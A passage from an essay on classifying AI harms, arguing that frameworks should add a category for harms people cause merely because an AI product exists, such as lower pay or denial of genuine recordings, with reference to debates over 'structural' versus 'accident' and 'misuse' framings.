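Classifications normally leave some harms out. Slattery and colleagues found that existing frameworks cover eight of their 24 subdomains on average, and a gap in one framework does little damage if people also use another that fills it. Harms without delegation are easier to miss, because most definitions start from what an AI system does or what people do with it. A regulator could work through several frameworks and never ask what people will do merely because a product exists. Nobody has measured these harms, so the damage from overlooking them is unknown. It could be small for pay and very large for nuclear weapons, even if a war is unlikely.

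A catch-all category would include these harms but could obscure how to address them. Lower pay and the flash crash might both count as structural, but better controls on trading software would not help the bookkeeper. The label can also affect whom people blame. In the discussion below *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah wrote that "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this counted against the word, but he worried that people who hear "accident" will think developers only need to be more careful. Calling the insurer's early job cuts structural could similarly obscure its board's choice to stop hiring.

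It would be better to add harm from availability alongside the four combinations. A company reviewing a new product would then also have to ask who will act differently because the product exists, even if they never use it. With bookkeeping software, these people would include employers who are negotiating pay, and with a video generator, officials who want to deny a genuine recording.

This category would be useful by Critch and Russell's standard because it points to remedies other than repairing an AI system, such as the firm's promise to the bookkeeper and the agreement on missile distances.

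However, a review of new products would miss fears about AI that nobody has built. If a government wrongly believes that a rival can use AI to track its submarines, there may be no developer to question and no product to review.
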